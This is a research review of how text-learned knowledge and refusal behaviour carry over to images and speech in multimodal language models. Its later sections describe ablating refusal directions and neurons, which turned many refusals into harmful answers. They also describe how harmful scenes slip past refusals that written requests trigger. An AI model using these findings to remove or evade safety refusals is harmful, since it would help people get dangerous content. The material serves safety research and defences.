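Adapted models need no such map inside the language backbone, because the backbone began as the text model. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), Gan and colleagues took directions from text-only backbones and added them to the multimodal models built on those backbones, without rotating them. The models became better at reasoning about pictures, including pictures from collections the researchers had not used to choose the directions. So at least some directions learned from text remain usable after a model has trained on images.

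## Whether knowledge learned from text applies to what a model sees

Directions taken from a text-only model can still influence the vision-language model built on it, but only when a researcher adds them. Researchers can test whether a model applies its text knowledge without this help by leaving a piece of knowledge out of the image training, so that the model could only have learned it from text.

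### Birds without the word "bird"

Xu and colleagues did this with their koala-recognising system, in which training changes only the projector. They used 17,336 photographs of 1,216 kinds of thing, grouped under 53 broader categories such as bird, vehicle and dessert. They trained the projector on yes-or-no questions about the specific kinds, such as "Is there a parrot in this image?" In the strictest version, no training question mentioned a broader category. The encoder, DINOv2, was trained without text. If the system answers that a new photograph of a parrot contains a bird, the link between parrots and birds must come from the language model.

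The test didn't have equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, so Xu and colleagues used a score that gives both the same weight. For each of the two answers, let P be how often the model is right when it gives that answer, and R how often it gives that answer when it should. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and the score is the average of the two F1 values, multiplied by 100. Always giving the more common answer scores 39.2, and flipping a coin would score just under 50. With a Qwen3 backbone of eight billion parameters, the system scored 78.4 on the broader categories.

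Xu and colleagues also tried smaller backbones with random weights. The projector still learned to recognise parrots and koalas in new photographs, but the system stayed close to chance on the broader categories "bird" and "animal". Trained versions of the same backbones did consistently better. The projector can therefore learn specific kinds with almost any backbone, but recognising that a parrot is a bird depends on what the backbone learned from text.

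### Kayaks called crows

The language model might just be following a rule that anything called a crow is a bird. To test this, Xu and colleagues trained new projectors on wrong labels. In one version, they swapped names between unrelated categories, labeling photographs of kayaks "crow" and photographs of hummus "cardinal". In another, they swapped names only within a category, labeling photographs of penguins "crow" and photographs of eagles "cardinal".

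The system scored 79.8 when the swaps stayed within categories, about the same as with the correct labels, but only 50.0, which is chance level, when the swaps crossed categories. The words had the same relations to each other in both versions, but the photographs in each category looked less alike when the swaps crossed categories. The average cosine similarity between the DINOv2 vectors of a category's photographs was 0.27 with the correct labels or swaps within categories, and 0.12 with swaps across them.

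A plausible explanation is that the projector can learn a name without connecting it to everything the backbone has learned about that name. To label a kayak as a crow, the projector only has to produce a vector that makes the backbone answer "yes" to "crow", and that vector may be nothing like the one for the word. When all the birds look somewhat alike, the projector is more likely to map them to one region, where the backbone treats them as birds.

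The results for correctly labelled categories are consistent with this explanation. Categories whose members looked more alike transferred better, whereas how well the backbone knew a category from text made no detectable difference. Xu and colleagues also swapped the names of whole categories, for example giving photographs of school supplies the names of birds, so that each category still looked coherent. The score was 51.5, compared with 57.5 for correct labels on the same reduced data, and the difference was not statistically significant. They take this as further support for the role of coherence. But random guessing would also score about 50 here, so even the correct labels scored only slightly above chance, and the comparison is weak evidence.

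Many concepts that matter for safety cover things that look nothing alike. Hazards, for example, include a bottle of bleach, a frayed cable and an open window on a high floor. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that a model would apply text knowledge about hazards to photographs less easily than text knowledge about birds, although they did not test a concept like "hazard". They trained only a projector, on one kind of question, and larger training programmes may connect pictures to text knowledge more thoroughly.

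### Facts about things in pictures

Facts about particular people, places and objects are a harder test than common knowledge, such as that a parrot is a bird. Models often recall these facts less well from a picture than from a name. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024) was an early study of this gap. It tested each model only on people and things the model could recognise, so failure to identify the picture could not explain the result.

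*Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) used stricter conditions, keeping a question only if the model could identify the thing in the picture, could answer when given both the picture and the name, and could not guess the answer from a meaningless image. On the remaining questions, seven models averaged 84.7% accuracy when given the name and a meaningless image, but 42.05% when given the picture without the name.

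The gap also appeared in arithmetic, not just with landmarks such as Stonehenge. In one task, the models had to add or multiply using a handwritten digit. They answered 98.66% of problems like "5 + 17" correctly, but only 31.28% when the question referred to "the digit in the image", even though they had identified the digit correctly. These overall figures probably exaggerate the gap, because Ashok and colleagues kept only questions that the models answered correctly when given the name.

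*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 vision-language models on questions about subjects from Wikipedia, such as which country a glacier is in. Each model answered 1,000 questions, and the only requirement for including a question was that the model had identified the subject in the picture. For comparison, the original text model answered the questions with the subject's name instead of the picture. Natively multimodal models answered both versions themselves. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models, with and without an instruction to reason in writing first.

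| Model | Name | Picture | Name, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68 | 56 | 72 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49 | 53 | 52 | 56 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |

Eleven of the 14 models did worse with pictures. The drop was largest for the LLaVA models, which developers had adapted from text models using relatively little image training. Pixtral-Large also did worse, despite having 124 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-VL is also an adapted model, but its further training covered more than four trillion tokens, and its largest version did slightly better with pictures than its text backbone did with names. A model can therefore learn to apply its text knowledge fully to pictures, but attaching an image encoder doesn't guarantee that it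 will.

### Recognising the subject too late

*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) summarises how a text model recalls a fact in two steps. First, the part of each layer that processes tokens separately adds information about the subject to the vectors for its name. Attention then carries the relevant fact to the position where the model produces its answer. Venhoff and colleagues found that the first step happens in early layers. They argue that when a LLaVA model is given a picture, those layers run before the model has identified what the picture shows.

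They tested this by using probes to identify which of 50 kinds of thing a picture showed. In three LLaVA models, the probes did poorly until the middle or later layers. In Gemma 3 and the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, which had little or no gap in recall, the probes did well from the first layers on. Ashok and colleagues found a related pattern in another LLaVA model: when it failed to connect a picture with a known fact, its answer took shape in later layers than when it succeeded. A probe could flag these failures with more than 92% accuracy, so a developer could at least use one to warn users.

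For each of the three LLaVA models, Venhoff and colleagues then took 100 questions that the model had answered wrongly from the picture but its text backbone had answered correctly from the name. They copied the text model's early-layer outputs for the name into the vision-language model while it processed the picture. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they copied the same outputs to random positions. The later layers can evidently use facts from the text model when they receive them. But the copied outputs contain information about the subject as well as the facts, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

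A more direct test is to run the model once, copy its later activations for the picture into earlier layers, and run it again. The early layers then receive a picture that the model has already partly recognised. If late recognition were the whole problem, this should largely solve it. It corrected only 13% of Venhoff and colleagues' questions, no better than the random positions. Across Nikankin and colleagues' five tasks, the same method raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about a third of the gap between pictures and text, but the gain for factual recall was between 0.3 and 2.4 points. Late recognition may be part of the explanation, but moving it earlier does little for facts, perhaps because early layers can't use activations in the form that later layers produce.

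Written reasoning helped more. With it, Pixtral-Large answered 71% of questions correctly from pictures, almost as many as its text backbone did from names. This fits Venhoff and colleagues' account, because once the model has written "Perito Moreno Glacier", the early layers can process the name as ordinary text. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) gives a different reason for the gap when the picture shows a page of text. Models then wrote much shorter answers and skipped the intermediate steps, and the study attributes most of their errors to this rather than to a failure to retrieve knowledge. Asking for reasoning would help in either case, and both explanations could be right, each for its own kind of picture.

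The gap persists in newer models. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced words in questions with matching pictures, which lowered accuracy in every model tested. The drop was 13.5 points with one picture and around 20 with more, but it was smaller in models trained to reason. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy on questions about cultural objects and customs fell by about 8 to 28 points when models worked from a picture, with the largest drop for GPT-5.2. The models also had trouble identifying what the pictures showed, which explains part of the drop.

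Sometimes a model fails a question about a picture mainly because it never learned the relevant fact from text, and a better connection between pictures and text can't supply that fact. *GraphSeer* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on two sets of questions about photographs. The model could name the subject for 35% of the questions in one set and 47% in the other, but it answered only 6% and 11% correctly. When the question included the name, accuracy rose only to 8% and 14%.

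### When expectation overrides the picture

Models also make the opposite mistake of applying general knowledge that the picture contradicts. For example, a model may report four legs on a dog with three because dogs usually have four. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested this with pictures of 91 kinds of animal, each with one extra leg.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test. It uses 554 pairs of realistic generated images that differ in one countable feature, such as a cat with one tail and the same cat with three. Sixteen models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, chose the right number for 91.6% of the ordinary images but only 49.5% of the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, although they saw each image for only a few seconds. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary images, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones.

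In 77% of the errors, the model gave the usual number for that kind of thing. Models gave the usual number in 64–67% of cases when Alzahrani and colleagues had removed a part, compared with 22–36% when they had added one. This could matter for safety, because hazards often come from a missing part, such as the guard on a saw. A model that recognises the saw might report that the guard is there, though the study did not test hazards.

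Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models did not need the word to give the usual number. They must have recognised the subject in the picture and relied on what they knew about it. That doesn't prove the knowledge came from text, since the models could also have learned it from images. Nearly every photograph of a dog, for example, shows one with four legs.

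It is also unclear how much correct information the models had but ignored. In *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026), sampling eight answers instead of one raised the chance that at least one was right by 15 to 22 points. The paper concludes that the models had access to the visual evidence but that expectations suppressed it. The gain is weak evidence for this, because eight guesses are more likely than one to include the right answer, even from a model that ignores the picture. Alzahrani and colleagues tested the idea more directly and found that two models attended more to the parts being counted when they counted correctly, by 35% and 20%. But when the researchers increased this attention in 14 models, accuracy on the altered images rose by only 3.3 points, even with the best settings for each model.

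Other remedies were about as weak. Warning the models that some images were altered raised their accuracy to 53.8%, and letting four open models reason first added 3.8 points. Written reasoning can thus close much of the gap in recalling facts but do little to correct a false expectation. One possible explanation is that reasoning helps a model retrieve what it knows. Here the model has already retrieved the usual number and needs to look at the picture again.

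The two kinds of failure are compatible. A model has to identify a particular glacier precisely before it can recall where that glacier is, but to recall how many legs a dog has, it only needs to recognise a dog, which it does easily. Knowledge learned from text therefore seems to apply to pictures most readily when it concerns what is typical of a category, which is also when it is most likely to make the model miss an exception.

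### Neurons shared by text and vision-language models

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, looked for neurons that text models share with related vision-language models. They defined a neuron as one row or column of a weight matrix, and counted it as active if setting it to zero changed its layer's output by more than a fixed amount on every problem in a set. The text models worked on school arithmetic problems, and the vision-language models on geometry problems with diagrams.

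For Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the text model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 6,312 neurons were active in at least one model and 4,703 in both, an overlap of 74.5%. Across five pairs of models, the overlap ranged from 48% to 74.5%.

This figure is higher than the 18% overlap that Nikankin and colleagues found between circuits for text and for images, but the two studies measured different things. Cui and colleagues' inputs included the solution that each model had written, so even the vision-language models were processing a lot of text. Many of the shared neurons may deal with that text rather than the diagram. Nikankin and colleagues also subtracted the overlap expected by chance, which Cui and colleagues did not. The high figure is good evidence that a vision-language model keeps much of its text machinery for working through a written solution, but weaker evidence that the picture activates the same concepts.

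Cui and colleagues also ablated the shared neurons in three vision-language models, and every score fell to zero. Removing the same number of neurons at random did much less damage. For example, it lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on one measure of visual mathematics from 48.8 to 36.4. The researchers conclude that the shared neurons are necessary for reasoning and specific to it.

The zeros support the first claim but not the second. One of the tests, POPE, asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. It requires almost no reasoning, and guessing would get about half the answers right, so a score of zero suggests that the model could no longer produce a usable answer. The ablation seems to have removed something the model needs for any task, so the zeros can't show that particular concepts or reasoning steps are shared.

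In their last and more informative experiment, they took the difference in weights between the text model and the vision-language model, simplified it, and added part of it only to the shared neurons in the vision-language model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score for solutions to visual mathematics problems rose from 37.5 to 42.1, and a related three-billion-parameter model's score on science questions rose from 52.5 to 75.1. Both models' scores on POPE hardly changed. Skills trained in text can therefore improve answers about pictures without further image training.

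The benefit was uneven, however. Three other models changed by less than one point on the same mathematics measure.

### Steering answers about pictures with text

Steering tests a narrower claim, that a direction learned from text has a useful effect when the model receives a picture. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan and colleagues looked for directions for concepts such as spatial relations and counting. For each concept, they wrote 20 sentences like "The cat is on the table" and marked the word that expressed it, here "on". Their most successful method took the text model's average activation for the marked words and subtracted its average for other words in the same sentences. They added the resulting vector to the activations of the vision-language model built on that text model. They used 500 to 600 questions about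 pictures to choose the layer and the vector's strength, and tested the result on 150 others.

On questions about where objects were, accuracy rose from 76.0% to 83.3% in the smallest model, PaliGemma2-3B, and from 73.3% to 80.7% in Idefics3-8B. The largest gain on counting with any of the methods was 3.3 points. With 150 questions, that is five more correct answers, compared with 11 for the largest spatial gain. As a baseline, the researchers wrote 30 instructions telling the model to concentrate on positions or numbers and used the one that worked best in training. It changed accuracy by −2.0 to +2.0 points, so the vectors helped more than a written instruction.

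The results on other collections of pictures are stronger. Gan and colleagues kept the layer and strength already chosen and tested three models on five new sets of questions. The vectors raised accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.0 for the instructions. The largest gain was in counting simple geometric objects, where Idefics3 went from 59.8% to 94.0%. But on one set of spatial questions, Idefics3 got slightly worse, while the two PaliGemma2 models improved by 12.7 and 6.4 points.

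The vector is the same for every picture, so it can't supply the number of objects in a particular one. Idefics3 must already have had most of the information it needed to count them, and the vector helped it use that information or express the answer properly. It isn't certain that the concept of counting caused the improvement. Gan and colleagues compared the vectors with instructions but did not report a test with random vectors of the same size. They also found that a vector from words for attributes, such as "red" and "beautiful", improved answers about spatial relations, so part of the benefit may come from a more general change in how the model processes the question.

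Gan and colleagues gave PaliGemma2-10B a plain yellow-orange image and added a direction for "red", taken from the model's text backbone, to the activations for the image. As they increased the strength, the model's most likely answer changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red. Other pairs of colours also passed through the shades between them, such as purple between red and blue. The text direction appears to have combined with the colour in the image, since merely making the model more likely to say "red" would not explain why "orange" came first. We would expect this if the model represents both in a common form at that layer.

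## Whether refusals learned in text respond to images and speech

Gan and colleagues added text directions for counting, positions and colour to vision-language models. Researchers have done similar experiments with refusal, which is easier to test than a moral judgment about a pictured dilemma or a robot's response to a hazardous task. The results bear mainly on two premises of the argument that learned values survive: that a harmful picture or spoken request activates the concept of harm learned from text, and that this concept then triggers a refusal.

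### The refusal direction

Researchers compute a refusal direction in the same way as the direction between animals and tools, but from requests that a model refuses and requests that it answers. They usually take the activations at the last position before the reply begins:

r = (μ_refused − μ_answered) / ‖μ_refused − μ_answered‖

Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in text models depends largely on this one direction, and later studies adapt their method. Some of these studies group requests by whether they are harmful rather than by whether the model refused them.

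Either way, the refused requests are mostly harmful and the answered ones mostly harmless, so r combines the model's recognition of harm with its decision to refuse. Foo and Lee point out that the two may have separate directions. If so, a picture could activate one without the other.

### Spoken requests

Foo and Lee took 588 harmful requests from standard safety tests and had a speech program read them aloud. They paired each with a harmless request on the same subject, such as how a security team contains malware. They then measured a model's lean towards refusal from the first token of its reply:

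G = log Σ_refusal e^z − log Σ_compliance e^z

Here, z is the model's score for a token. The first sum covers tokens that tend to start a refusal, such as "Sorry", and the second covers tokens that tend to start a helpful answer, such as "Sure". Qwen2.5-Omni averages 6.85 for harmful spoken requests, a value at which a refusal opener is about 940 times as likely as a helpful one.

They computed the direction at layer 16 twice, once from the spoken requests and once from the same requests typed into the backbone. When the model processed speech, removing the typed direction had 99% of the effect of removing the spoken one. When it processed typed requests, removing the spoken direction had 73% of the effect of removing the typed one. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.76, so they are similar but not identical.

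This is good evidence that speech and text lead to refusal through much the same mechanism in Qwen2.5-Omni, the only model in which Foo and Lee tested the transfer. But they computed both directions after the model had learned to process speech, so the result doesn't show how much the direction had changed since the backbone was a text-only model.

The shared route seems to run through the backbone. Removing the corresponding direction from the projector's output changed G by only 0.013, and removing 16 directions there changed it by 0.14. Setting the encoder's output to zero lowered G by 4.7, so the model was using the sound. Removing a direction inside the backbone also had a far larger effect than removing one where the sound enters it in four other speech models.

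Every clip was a reading of a written text, so the model may convert speech into something like a transcript and then refuse the transcript. Shared wording can't be the whole explanation, because when Foo and Lee reworded 47 of the requests, removing the direction still had 75% as much effect as it had on the original clips. But the reworded requests can be transcribed too, so this result doesn't rule out that the model relies on something like a transcript. None of the tests involved harm that only a tone of voice or a background noise would reveal, and all the voices were synthetic.

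The effect was inflated because the harmless requests were written from templates and the harmful ones were ordinary commands, so the direction partly separated two styles of writing. With naturally worded harmless requests, removing the direction lowered G by 1.79 instead of 7.10, still far more than the drop of 0.03 at layer 8.

The first token is also an imperfect predictor of the full reply. Removing a direction lowered G by 5.6 to 7.7 in four models, but it replaced 75% of refusals with harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni, 49% in Voxtral, 10% in Ultravox and none in DeSTA2.5. Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 had a stronger tendency to refuse before the removal, which may explain part of the difference.

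### A text direction applied to pictures

Pictures are a harder test, since most contain no words. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) computed r from typed requests alone. They asked Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5 to caption safe and unsafe pictures, and changed each activation h to

h′ = h + α(h·r)r

This moves an activation further towards refusal if it already points that way, and further away if it doesn't, with α setting the strength. At the great majority of layers, the models then refused more of the unsafe pictures than the safe ones. A direction computed from typed requests must therefore capture some of the difference between safe and unsafe pictures.

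It also picks up something that all pictures have in common. At layer 10 of Gemma 3, steering made the model refuse 96.4% of the safe pictures. D'Incà and colleagues looked at another layer of the same model and found that the activations for safe and unsafe pictures alike pointed strongly towards refusal. They estimated the common part by averaging the activations for randomly coloured images that show nothing, then subtracted it:

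h_c = h − μ_neutral

After the subtraction, unsafe pictures lay closer to the refused requests and safe pictures closer to the answered ones. The finished method also limits where and how strongly it steers, but the subtraction is essential for some models. Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the safe pictures without it and 7.3% with it.

The models over-refused safe pictures only when D'Incà and colleagues steered them. Without steering, the five models in the main test refused at most 0.5% of safe pictures and between 0.2% and 22.9% of unsafe ones. An activation can thus point strongly along r without producing a refusal, so a monitor that measured only how strongly activations point along r could raise many false alarms on pictures.

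The low refusal rates for unsafe pictures are less alarming than they seem, because the task was to write a caption, and a content moderator or a blind user may have good reason to want an unsafe picture described.

### What the presence of an image does to refusal

Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, measured the common effect of images more directly. They gave five models the same written request with and without an image, and took the difference in activations at three layers of each model. Harmless images and images from safety tests shifted the activations in much the same direction, with cosine similarities between 0.75 and 0.99. The direction of the shift evidently depends mostly on the presence of an image rather than its content.

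In all 15 cases, this shift had a positive cosine similarity with the text refusal direction, averaging 0.35. D'Incà and colleagues interpret what pictures have in common as a push towards refusal, whereas Yin and colleagues interpret the shift as a push towards compliance. The cosine alone can't show which interpretation is right, because its sign depends on the order in which the two averages are subtracted.

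Behavioural results partly support Yin and colleagues. When harmful requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B refused without an image were paired with one, the model refused only 15.9% of them. Subtracting the shift raised this to 61.9%, while subtracting a random vector of the same length made no difference. But these tests counted a reply as a refusal only if it began with a stock refusal phrase. When a language model judged the replies instead, the five models refused 81–95% of the requests with an image even before the shift was subtracted. Subtracting it then added an average of 8 percentage points, compared with 41 when refusals were counted by stock phrases.

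The two teams also measured different things. Yin and colleagues measured the change an image makes to a request's activation, whereas D'Incà and colleagues measured the position of the total activation for a picture, including whatever the caption request contributes.

Adding an image may affect refusals differently in different models. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested ten models with harmful written requests in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026). Adding a blank image lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate from 90.7% to 85.2% but raised Qwen3-VL-2B's from 85.6% to 95.6%. With harmless questions, an unrelated everyday photograph raised Gemma 4's refusal rate from 1.8% to 19.2%, slightly more than a harmful picture did. Some of those refusals may have been replies that the photograph didn't contain the answer.

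### The same harm shown and written out

Li and colleagues built their test from 472 harmful intentions. In one condition, they paired a harmful picture with an unrelated harmless question, and nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time. A low refusal rate is appropriate here because a picture of a weapon, for example, is no reason to refuse a question about history.

A more informative condition used a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity in the image. The image showed either a harmful scene or the harmful request written out as text. Since the instruction was the same, any difference in refusals must come from the image. The table gives the percentage of requests each model refused, with the ordinary typed request for comparison.

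| Model | Typed request | Neutral instruction, harm written in the image | Neutral instruction, harmful scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 78.8 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 72.3 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 95.1 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 97.6 | 88.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 89.2 | 57.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 87.1 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 100.0 | 93.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 93.9 | 50.8 |
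| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 61.7 | 10.4 |

All ten models refused less often when the image showed the harmful scene than when the harm was written, by 6 to 51 percentage points. The average refusal rate was 88% for written harm and 65% for scenes. The models clearly do refuse some harmful pictures, and four of them refused nearly 90% or more of the scenes. We can't tell from these figures how much of this comes from training on text, because developers may also have trained the models to refuse harmful pictures.

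The last four models in the table are natively multimodal, according to their developers. The highest and lowest rates for harmful scenes both come from this group, so learning from images early doesn't reliably close the gap.

The gap probably overstates the problem somewhat. A sentence can state a harmful purpose, while a picture of household chemicals, for example, doesn't show what someone plans to do with them. Li and colleagues also kept only intentions that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text, which inflates the refusal rate for typed requests.

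Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap in a pilot test reported in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*. The model responded safely, by refusing or giving a warning, 98.3% of the time when the text expressed the danger, but 53.3% of the time when the text sounded innocent and only the picture revealed the danger. The second task is harder than Li and colleagues' neutral instruction because the model has to notice that the picture changes the meaning of an everyday question.

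There is less evidence about closed commercial models. On the harmful requests in *DUAL-Bench* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 models refused outright about 3% of the time. At most 12.9% of their responses were safe completions, which help without supplying the harmful part. Some of the requests only asked for a description of an image, so refusing would not always have been the best response. Newer models may behave differently.

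### Neurons and directions behind refusal

Li and colleagues then looked for the neurons that cause refusals. They selected neurons whose activity differed between harmful requests that a model refused and harmless ones that it answered, and set each to its average value on harmless requests. They counted a neuron as causing refusals if this lowered the probability of a refusal clearly more than the same change did in 300 comparison neurons. Other neurons can take over when some stop working, so they repeated the search twice, each time after switching off the neurons they had already found.

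For typed requests, the search found between 48 and 130 neurons per model, with an average of 88, or less than 0.01% of the total. For pictures with the neutral instruction, it found between none and nine. It found none in Gemma 4, even though the model refused more than 90% of those pictures. It also found none in GLM-4.1V, but this is weak evidence because that model hardly ever refused.

Despite the low counts, refusals of pictures depend partly on the neurons behind refusals of text. Switching off the text neurons lowered refusals of harmful scenes by about 20 points on average, from 65%, and refusals of harmful written requests by 43 points, from 92%. In Gemma 4, the two drops were almost equal, at 26 and 27 points. Switching off the picture neurons had no consistent effect. Refusals of pictures may also depend on many neurons whose individual effects are too small for this search to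 detect.

The text neurons also do not account for every refusal of text requests. Switching them off lowered refusals of typed requests like those used in the search by only 9 to 33 points. In some models, this mostly removed stock phrases such as "I cannot", and the models still declined in other words.

Li and colleagues also conclude that refusal of text depends on about five directions at a layer, while refusal of pictures depends on at least 50. They looked for the directions that best separate harmful from safe inputs and removed increasing numbers of them. The table shows how much this changed the share of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's replies that contained a stock refusal phrase, in percentage points.

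| Directions removed | Text | Text, random directions | Pictures | Pictures, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 20 | −6 | −2 | −37 | −15 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 |

These numbers support the conclusion less than they seem to. For pictures, removing one direction lowered refusals by 25 points more than removing a random one, and removing 50 lowered them by 28 points more than removing 50 random ones. So most of the extra drop from removing more directions also occurs with random ones. For text, the effect stops growing after five directions but never exceeds 7 points, so the method may have missed the directions that matter most there.

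In three other models, all from the Qwen3-VL family, the effect for pictures was 9 to 35 points larger with 50 directions than with five, but Li and colleagues report no random comparison for them. They also report no picture results for natively multimodal models, so the evidence that those models resemble the others comes from the neuron counts. The study gives good evidence that no small set of neurons controls refusal of pictures, but it is still unclear how many directions are involved.

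### Whether the harm goes unrecognised

A model might help with a harmful request because it doesn't recognise the harm in the picture, or because it recognises the harm but this doesn't trigger a refusal. Better perception would fix only the first problem.

Xiao and colleagues read 200 unsafe replies by Qwen3-VL-8B. In 37% of them, the model seemed to overlook the important part of the picture. For example, when someone asked how to invite a friend to play a piano duet with both hands, the model wrote a cheerful invitation, even though the picture suggested that the friend might not be able to play that way. In the other 63%, the model responded to the risky detail but didn't treat it as a risk. For example, it wrote an enthusiastic post for someone who planned to eat 1,000 burgers in 24 hours. These proportions are based only on the replies, so the 37% would include any cases where the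 model noticed the detail but didn't mention it.

In *V-DEAL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested recognition separately from refusal in six models that process video. The models refused 53.1% of the time when a harmful video came with a harmful question, but 14.2% of the time when the same video came with a harmless-sounding question on the same subject. Yet when asked about 300 of the videos, they at least partly identified the harmful intent in 89.9% of their answers. The models that described the videos most accurately were not consistently safer.

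Zhang and colleagues also computed a refusal direction for each model from other safety data, some of it with images. In all six models, a harmful video paired with a harmless-sounding question activated this direction less than a harmful typed question did. In four of them, the video and question together activated it more than the question alone. They take this as a sign that the models partly detect the harm. But they had no harmless videos for comparison, and Yin and colleagues' results suggest that even a harmless video might shift the activations.

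The refusal rates are rough. The language model told to classify the reply text counted Qwen2-VL as refusing 91% of the harmless-sounding questions when there was no video, but Qwen2-VL may just have replied that it had nothing to look at.

The 89.9% figure shows that the models can recognise harmful intent when someone asks about the video, but not that they do so while answering a different question. Chlapanis and colleagues found a similar difference with abstract words, where models rated emotional qualities well when asked but often left them out when choosing what to mention. Xiao and colleagues' larger group also fits this pattern. A model that recognises 1,000 burgers may never have considered whether eating them all is dangerous.

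Measurements of attention are weaker evidence. Xiao and colleagues found that harmful words in explicit harmful requests received 16.2% of the attention to the text, while the harmful parts of unsafe pictures received 3.0% of the attention to the image in failed cases. But an image usually has many more tokens than a short question, so a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean the model neglected those parts.

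A model might also recognise harm in a picture too late to refuse. Venhoff and colleagues found that some adapted models identify the subject of a picture only in their middle or later layers. In Qwen3-VL-8B, an added direction increases refusal most strongly in layers 19 to 30. If the model identifies the subject only around those layers, it may have too few left to judge whether the picture shows something dangerous. Nobody has tested whether this affects refusals.

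If it were the main cause, written reasoning should help, because the model could first describe the danger in words. But in Li and colleagues' results, the thinking version of Qwen3.5-9B refused only 50.8% of the harmful scenes, while the ordinary version refused 93.4%. Reasoning may help only if the model uses it to consider the risk.

The evidence best fits an explanation between the two simple ones. The models often identify what a picture shows and can classify it as harmful when asked, but don't do so while answering an innocent-sounding question. Researchers could test this by applying a harm probe trained on typed requests while a model gives an unsafe answer about a picture. They would first need to confirm that the probe doesn't respond to pictures in general.

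### Repairs that reuse text safety training

If a model has learned from text to refuse harmful requests, developers may be able to extend those refusals to pictures without teaching them again. One approach is to bring image vectors closer to text vectors. Yang, Stice and colleagues measured the distance between the regions that the two kinds of vector occupy, called the modality gap, in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025). Models with a larger gap gave more unsafe answers to harmful requests that came with a picture. The correlation was 0.71 for the gap in the finished models and 0.78 for the gap after the projector's first training. But the study compared only a handful of older models, such as LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, and correlations of this size could easily arise by chance among so few.

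Their experiment is stronger evidence. While training the projector on captions, Yang and colleagues added a penalty for the distance between image vectors v and text vectors t:

loss = caption loss + α · average of ‖v − t‖²

The resulting LLaVA model gave up to 16.3% fewer unsafe answers, although this training contained no safety examples. How the projector places image vectors therefore affects whether the backbone's refusals work. The result concerns harmful written requests with an image attached, so it doesn't show that the model became better at recognising harm in the image.

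D'Incà and colleagues' method leaves all the weights unchanged and uses only typed requests and coloured images. It raised refusals of unsafe pictures to between 43% and 79% in the five models, while refusals of safe pictures stayed at or below about 10%. It also raised refusals of harmful videos, but unevenly, from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL and only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL3.5. One model, Qwen3.5, did much worse on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with pictures. Its score fell from 50.8% to 38.2%, partly because it refused ordinary questions.

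Xiao and colleagues aimed to make a model consider risks instead of just refusing more often. They took the model's average activation for harmful text it had refused and subtracted its average activation for risky pictures it had failed to refuse. The most selective of the resulting directions came from layers, such as layer 16 in Qwen3-VL-8B, just before those that most directly affect refusal. They then refined the chosen direction with 300 risky picture requests and 217 harmless ones, again without changing the model's weights.

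On a separate set of requests, the refined direction lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's unsafe replies from 46.7% to 19.8%. The share of replies that were both safe and helpful rose from 38% to 70%, so the model wasn't just refusing everything. The model's attention to the risky parts of pictures also increased. This is the best evidence that models can often make the necessary judgment but don't do so unprompted. But the refinement used examples with pictures, so the improvement didn't come from text training alone.

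Using written instructions alone, Zhang and colleagues cut video models' average rate of harmful replies from 48.3% to 0.8%. The instructions told the models to describe the visual evidence and consider it before deciding whether to refuse. All the test videos were harmful, so the result doesn't show how often the instructions would make a model refuse harmless ones. The models were also following an explicit rule about harmful videos, so the test doesn't show whether they would apply the refusals they had learned from text without such a rule.

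## Whether moral judgments stay the same when a scene is shown

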